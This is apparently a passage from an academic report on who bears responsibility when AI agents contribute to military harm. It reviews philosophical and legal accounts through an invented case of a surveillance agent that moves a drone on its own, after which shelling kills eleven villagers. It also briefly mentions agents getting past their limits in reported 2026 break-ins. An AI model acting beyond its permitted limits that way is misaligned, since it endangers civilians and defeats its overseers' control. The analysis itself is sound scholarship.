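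Directive 3000.09 allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need. The directive's general duty to test the weapon still applies. The waiver also makes clear who decided to go ahead without the approvals, and that person can be asked to justify the urgency.

If no weapons rule covers a planning agent, its deployer can skip the test without breaking the directive. The deployer still has a moral duty to test it, since anyone who knows that an agent's output may guide a strike has good reason to check it. But the authorities share the blame for a skipped test, because they could have required it. Their failure to require it would be hard to excuse as an oversight, since Solomon had pointed out that the directive doesn't fully address language models that advise people on targets.

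If no adequate test exists, blame depends partly on whether anyone had the job of developing one. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing new test methods for autonomy in weapons, so someone can be asked why there is no test for an armed agent. It assigns nobody the same task for agents that only draft plans. If the people responsible for test methods neglected the work, they share the blame for the harm that follows. If they tried hard and failed, the deployer, like the road agent's deployer, may have been reckless to go ahead without knowing the odds, but not necessarily.

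The hardest case is one in which everyone took the tests seriously. If the testers reasonably assigned an order to a tested family, but it differed from the tested orders in a way nobody had noticed, the agent's proposal could lead to deaths for which nobody seems blameworthy. Solomon would hold whoever approved the proposal legally and ethically responsible. That would always give the victims' families someone to hold responsible, but here the approver had even less chance than the testers of spotting the mistake.

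## Accepting responsibility in advance for behaviour nobody can list

Even if careful testing can't rule out deaths for which nobody seems blameworthy, an armed force could decide beforehand who will be responsible for them. Several philosophers have proposed ways to do this. Their proposals matter for open-ended agents because they don't require anyone to know what the machine might do, so a no-gap author who adopted one could drop the boundedness premise.

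An invented case can test all of them. In March, a general signs for an agent that assigns an army's surveillance drones. One drone watches a disused factory where the enemy stores ammunition, so that the gunners who shell it can hold their fire if civilians come near. In September, a soldier planning a party at a bar called the Bridge messages a friend that the Bridge is going to explode on Friday. The agent, which searches the soldiers' messages for threats, moves the drone from the factory to a real bridge nearby. Ten minutes later, eleven villagers shelter from a storm in the factory. The gunners' rules let them fire if the drone has seen no civilians there in the past half hour. They fire, and all eleven die.

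Nobody who built, tested or approved the agent had imagined anything like this. A human analyst who moved the drone in response to the same message without checking what it meant would be to blame.

### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens accept most of Sparrow's argument, including that it is unfair to blame a person who had no part in what the machine did. But they argue that a person can volunteer to be held responsible. They propose what they call a blank check, in which whoever holds the highest command, such as a president or a general, accepts blame or praise for whatever the machines do as a condition of holding the office.

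They argue that agreement alone links the leader to the machine's acts, just as it links the word "chair" to actual chairs. They admit that scapegoating also blames someone without a causal link, but they think informed consent makes the practice fair. If someone forces a leader to sign, that person becomes responsible instead.

The check is supposed to work even if nothing constrains the machine's choices, so it doesn't rely on the boundedness premise. A leader who is unsure whether the machines will behave acceptably shouldn't sign, and the machines shouldn't be deployed unless someone will. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to stop such weapons from being developed.

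On this view, the general accepted responsibility for the eleven deaths in March, along with everything else the agent might do. The families know whom to confront, which is an advantage when a dozen officers and contractors might otherwise blame one another.

But consent doesn't obviously make the general blameworthy. A mother might offer to serve her son's prison sentence, knowing what prison is like, and a court would still refuse because she didn't commit the crime. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but nobody thinks the guarantor did wrong. A signature can't make it true that the person who signed acted wrongly, even when it creates a duty to pay, resign or explain.

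Champagne and Tonkens expect an objection like this and reply that responsibility does not require a causal link. Their example is a ship's captain, who takes the blame for what the officers do even when no clear causal chain leads back to the captain. But a captain also supervises and disciplines those officers, which may be why the blame seems fair. The general likewise did more than the mother, by deciding to use the agent. If that is why blaming the general seems fairer, the decision justifies the blame and the signature adds little.

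The general may also not have been well enough informed to consent. The general knew that the agent would make choices nobody had foreseen, which is roughly what Champagne and Tonkens ask a signer to know. But suppose staff gave the agent access to the soldiers' messages in June. Without that access, the agent the general signed for in March could not have made this mistake. If the signature still covers the mistake, the general consented to any change other people might later make to the agent. An armed force could avoid this by requiring a new signature whenever someone changes the agent's model or tools, or a new general takes over.

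### The moral gambit

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think that the blank check assigns responsibility only in name, because it is based on people's position rather than what they intended and did. They want responsibility to be justified and fair, and the responsible person to accept it as a judgment on their own character.

Under a proposed "moral gambit", the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong, knowing that the weapon may do things nobody predicted. They take every precaution they can and hope that nothing does go wrong. They must accept this responsibility voluntarily, so an armed force can't order them to accept it or make it part of a job.

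Taddeo and Blanchard add eight recommendations. Armed forces should buy systems whose workings people can understand, assess how predictable they are, and ensure that the people who decide whether to use them understand the technology and have access to its development history. They should justify every use by weighing its risks against its benefits. They should also minimise the risk of deaths, provide redress when something goes wrong, and have auditors examine both the weapon and how they buy and use it.

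The general's agent doesn't meet the first of these recommendations. Taddeo and Blanchard want a system built in a form that people can understand directly, not one that merely comes with explanations, and large language models aren't built that way. If asked, an agent will give a plausible reason for moving the drone, but as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out, that reason may not be the true one.

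They also allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with a lethal weapon it would be a gamble with other people's lives. An unpredictable weapon might attack civilians, who are immune from attack at all times. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that any killing will be deliberate and within the rules of war, and a death that results from an officer's failed gamble does not meet that condition.

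For Taddeo and Blanchard, a weapon is lethal if its purpose is to kill or permanently injure people, whatever its actual effects. The surveillance agent isn't a weapon, so it isn't lethal in this sense, but its choice contributed to eleven deaths. If the objection is to gambling with lives, it shouldn't matter that the army bought the agent for surveillance, because the gunners relied on what it watched. The same reasoning would rule out the gambit for many agents that plan attacks or combine sensor reports.

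A voluntary gambit also leaves open whether a general is responsible after deploying the agent but refusing to accept responsibility for it. Taddeo and Blanchard can say that this general shouldn't have deployed it. But the families want to know whether the general is responsible now, and the refusal is a poor reason for saying no.

### What armed forces do with blame

Chomanski, another philosopher, doubts that armed forces would follow such recommendations. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomanski cites a 2014 Amnesty International report that found American military justice was largely self-policing. Investigators depended on soldiers' own accounts, and commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even if the case might raise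 questions about their own conduct. Voters and elected officials know little about military affairs, and only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010. An officer who doesn't expect any of these people to impose consequences risks little by accepting responsibility in advance.

Chomanski also worries that if the scheme did work, officers would expect blame for deaths an agent caused but not for deaths it could have prevented. Chomanski compares them to officials at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The team's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A general with the same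 fear might leave the agent switched off even if it would protect more villagers than an overworked staff could.

Both objections are about whether anyone will hold the general to account and what would follow. The general can be responsible either way, and Chomanski doesn't reject the gambit. The first objection is more damaging to Champagne and Tonkens, who rely on the fear of punishment to stop leaders from signing for machines they don't trust. The Pentagon's slow inquiry into the Minab strike gives leaders little reason to fear punishment.

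### Knowing that nobody can predict it

According to Miller (2025), politicians and commanders are responsible when their decision to deploy a weapon leads to unjust harm, if they knew or should have known that its results were unpredictable and could include great loss of life. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. So a general can't escape responsibility by refusing to formally accept it, or by pointing out that nobody could list what the agent might do.

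Miller connects this to a precautionary principle. Armed forces have to follow moral rules, such as the one against deliberately targeting civilians. If they don't understand a technology well enough to know whether using it will comply with those rules, they need a further principle to decide whether to use it. Leaders who ignore the precautionary principle are responsible, other things being equal, for the harm that follows. But Miller doesn't think unpredictability rules a weapon out. Unpredictability is easier to accept if the weapon can't learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates far from civilians, or if a nation's survival is at stake.

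The general's agent has no firepower, but it controls drones over a wide area, and its choices affect people in nearby villages. That was enough to show that it needed precautions. The general could have taken them by asking what would happen if a drone left its post for any reason, without imagining a message about a party. The army had written the half-hour rule when drones moved only on an officer's orders, and that officer would have warned the gunners. Once an agent could move the drones by itself, the gunners needed live pictures, or a hard limit that kept the agent from leaving the factory unwatched.

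So the general is at fault for some kinds of ignorance but not others. Nobody could have found out about the party message in advance, but the general could have learned about the half-hour rule by talking briefly with the gunners, and is to blame for not doing so.

A person can also be at fault for acting in ignorance, for example by giving a dangerous task to an agent without evidence that it is competent. A doctor who gives a patient a pill from an unlabelled bottle does wrong even if nobody could have said what was in it. But if the patient is dying and there is no other medicine, the doctor may be right to try the pill. Whether the general acted wrongly likewise depends partly on what else could have watched the factory.

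*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* goes further than Miller and blames any accountability gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That explanation fits the half-hour rule well, because someone should have revised it. It fits less well if the general and the staff had revised every rule they could think of and the agent had still caused deaths in another way.

Miller also explains how several people can be responsible for the same death. In one example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video of him, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. They share the aim of killing the man only if he really is planting a bomb, and none could achieve it alone. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

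An agent that took over the video analysis couldn't share this aim in Miller's sense, so the joint responsibility would fall on the remaining people. In the factory case, the general, the staff and the gunners all wanted to shell the building only if it was empty. But none of them moved the drone, and their shared aim doesn't show that any of them did wrong. Miller agrees that being responsible isn't the same as being blameworthy.

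His suggestion that institutions can create new responsibilities by redesigning jobs is more useful here. The army could have made one officer responsible for ensuring that no drone leaves a target while the gunners are free to fire on it. Blaming an officer who neglected this duty would be fair because the officer would have failed to do something, whereas signing a blank check doesn't establish any such failure. The villagers would also have been safer if the general had accepted specific duties in March as well as the blame. But someone has to think of each duty first, and an agent with many tasks will require many duties.

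### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Courts rarely apply the law of negligence to combat, but they have long experience of deciding what a careful person should have foreseen. They generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workers had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the vapour exploded, badly burning one of them. The boy won even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because anyone could foresee that a child who played with the lamps might get burned.

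This test helps the families because anyone could foresee that civilians might die if gunners shelled a building nobody was watching, even though nobody could have foreseen the agent's reason for moving the drone. To meet the test, a deployer needs to know the kinds of harm an agent might cause, but doesn't need to list everything it might do.

But it can be hard to say what counts as the same kind of accident. In *Doughty v Turner*, an English case decided soon after *Hughes*, a worker let a cover slip into a vat of very hot molten liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but instead an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt a minute or two later, burning a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the man lost his case. The general's lawyer could similarly argue that a drone leaving because an agent misread a message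 is a different kind of accident from a drone breaking down.

Some legal scholars doubt that agents' errors are foreseeable enough for anyone to be liable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the AI works. It adds that developers may know how their model tends to fail but not what people will use it for, while users know the purpose but may not know the model's weaknesses.

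Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an agent's autonomy shields people from liability because it hides the foresight and intent that courts look for. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user never asked for the copying. They propose that courts use the agent's operations as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the goals it pursued as evidence of those people's intent, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safety features as evidence of their care.

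Selbst's point is about whether an error was foreseeable, but the test in *Hughes* is whether the kind of harm was. In the factory case, anyone could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even though nobody could have foreseen the error that led to it. An agent's error can therefore be unforeseeable without giving its deployer a defence. Of the three kinds of evidence that Mukherjee and Chang propose, the safety features would help most here, because a court could ask whether anything was in place to stop the agent from leaving a target unwatched. The agent's predictions would be a poor guide to what the general could have foreseen, since the agent had read thousands of messages that the general never saw.

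To prove negligence, the families would have to show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the general failed to take reasonable care. The more tasks an agent has, the more kinds of harm its deployer must take care to prevent. After the break-ins that AI companies reported in 2026, these include harm an agent could do by getting past its limits.

### A theorem about shares of responsibility

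Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use mathematics to argue that responsibility can't always be assigned. They consider groups of people and AI agents who influence one another, and divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. The shares must meet four conditions, which the paper calls axioms:

1. Participants have a share only if their actions affected the chance of the outcome.
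2. No participant's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they knew and what they did.
3. At least one participant has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem is about groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and agents. For example, an agent positions drones, an officer gives new orders based on the drones' pictures, and the agent moves the drones again. Each agent's autonomy score is the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. According to the paper, if the lowest score in the loop is Λ, there are outcomes to which nobody in the loop could have given a probability above 1 − Λ.

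The second axiom then limits each share to at most 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* participants, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. The paper calls this threshold the accountability horizon.

In a loop of one officer and two agents where the lower score is 0.8, each share can be at most 0.2, so the three add up to at most 0.6. The remaining 0.4 belongs to nobody, even though the agents can have shares under the scheme. Better records or more oversight would help only if they made the agents less autonomous. The fourth axiom could be relaxed so that the shares need only add up to a half, but this would only raise the threshold for the loop from about 0.67 to 0.83.

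The contradiction requires only the first, second and fourth axioms, and someone who denies the gap can reject the second, which limits a person's share of responsibility for a harm to the probability they could give it. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a prisoner and pulls the trigger, and the prisoner dies. He could give this outcome a probability of only one in six, so by the second axiom he has at most a sixth of the responsibility. Yet everyone would hold him fully responsible, and the case involves no AI. On Himmelreich's account, the man is responsible for taking the risk, and he knew for certain that he was taking it.

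Simpson and Müller would reject the fourth axiom if it concerns blame, because they accept that some deaths are nobody's fault. Miller's account of joint responsibility doesn't fit that axiom either, since it holds each member of the drone crew responsible for the whole killing. Champagne and Tonkens reject the first two axioms, because on their account a person who accepts responsibility in advance needs no causal link to the outcome and no foresight of it.

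The proof also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. The general is outside the loop but affected every outcome of the agent's work by signing for the agent, which wouldn't have been running otherwise. The proof therefore seems to apply only if one treats the group as already at work and ignores the decision to set it up, which is the decision that matters most to many no-gap authors.

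The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks both that people should bear less responsibility when they can foresee less and that someone must always bear full responsibility. The revolver example shows that these two views conflict even without an agent, and a highly autonomous agent makes the conflict much more common.

### Whether a gap matters

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) grants that some harm may be nobody's responsibility but doubts that this matters much. An engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is negligent, and the vehicle's autonomy is no excuse. A gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say when that happens.

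In another version of the factory case, the general is more careful. The staff replace the half-hour rule, test the agent on a year of past operations and prevent it from leaving any listed target unwatched. The agent then causes deaths through a mistake that none of these precautions covers. People would have blamed a human analyst for the same mistake. Even careful people will sometimes fail to foresee such a mistake by an open-ended agent.

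Königs also asks what would be wrong with such a gap. People might take less care if nobody could blame them, but careless people remain blameworthy, so they still have a reason to be careful. It may also be fair to make people pay compensation even if they aren't to blame. Sparrow claims that soldiers owe it to their enemies that someone be responsible for their enemies' deaths. Königs replies that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect in this way. A government could express respect with a monument or a minute's silence, or better still by doing everything it can to avoid killing civilians.

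The reply about incentives depends on people being able to tell how much care is enough. If nobody has settled this for open-ended agents, a general can do too little without anyone being able to prove it. The reply about respect leaves out the explanation that the villagers' families might want, since a monument wouldn't tell them why the drone left. Someone answerable would owe them that explanation even if nobody was to blame, but Königs defines responsibility as being open to blame or praise, so the argument doesn't cover this kind of responsibility.

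Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to accept that gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. A hurricane far out at sea may harm nobody, but a calamity is harmful by definition, and Champagne thinks a "responsibility gap" is likewise bad by definition. Königs had anticipated this objection and said that if gaps are bad by definition, there aren't any. Champagne would count that as progress. But this is mostly a dispute about a word, and it doesn't help anyone decide how bad it is if nobody is to blame for the villagers' deaths.

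Champagne also denies that negligence can settle who is responsible for a truly autonomous machine. Its makers are negligent only if the harm can be connected to something they did, and there is no such connection if the machine makes its own decisions. If it suddenly murdered innocent people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. Champagne compares such a machine to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction. On this view, others can put pressure on the makers only before the machine's release, for instance by demanding that they publicly accept the consequences.

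Who built a language-model agent can make a great difference, however, as Drinkall's simulated wars showed. Champagne says that a machine isn't truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into what it did, and that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. By that standard, the general's agent is unpredictable but not autonomous, so the people who chose it, connected it to the soldiers' messages and kept the half-hour rule can't use its autonomy as an excuse.
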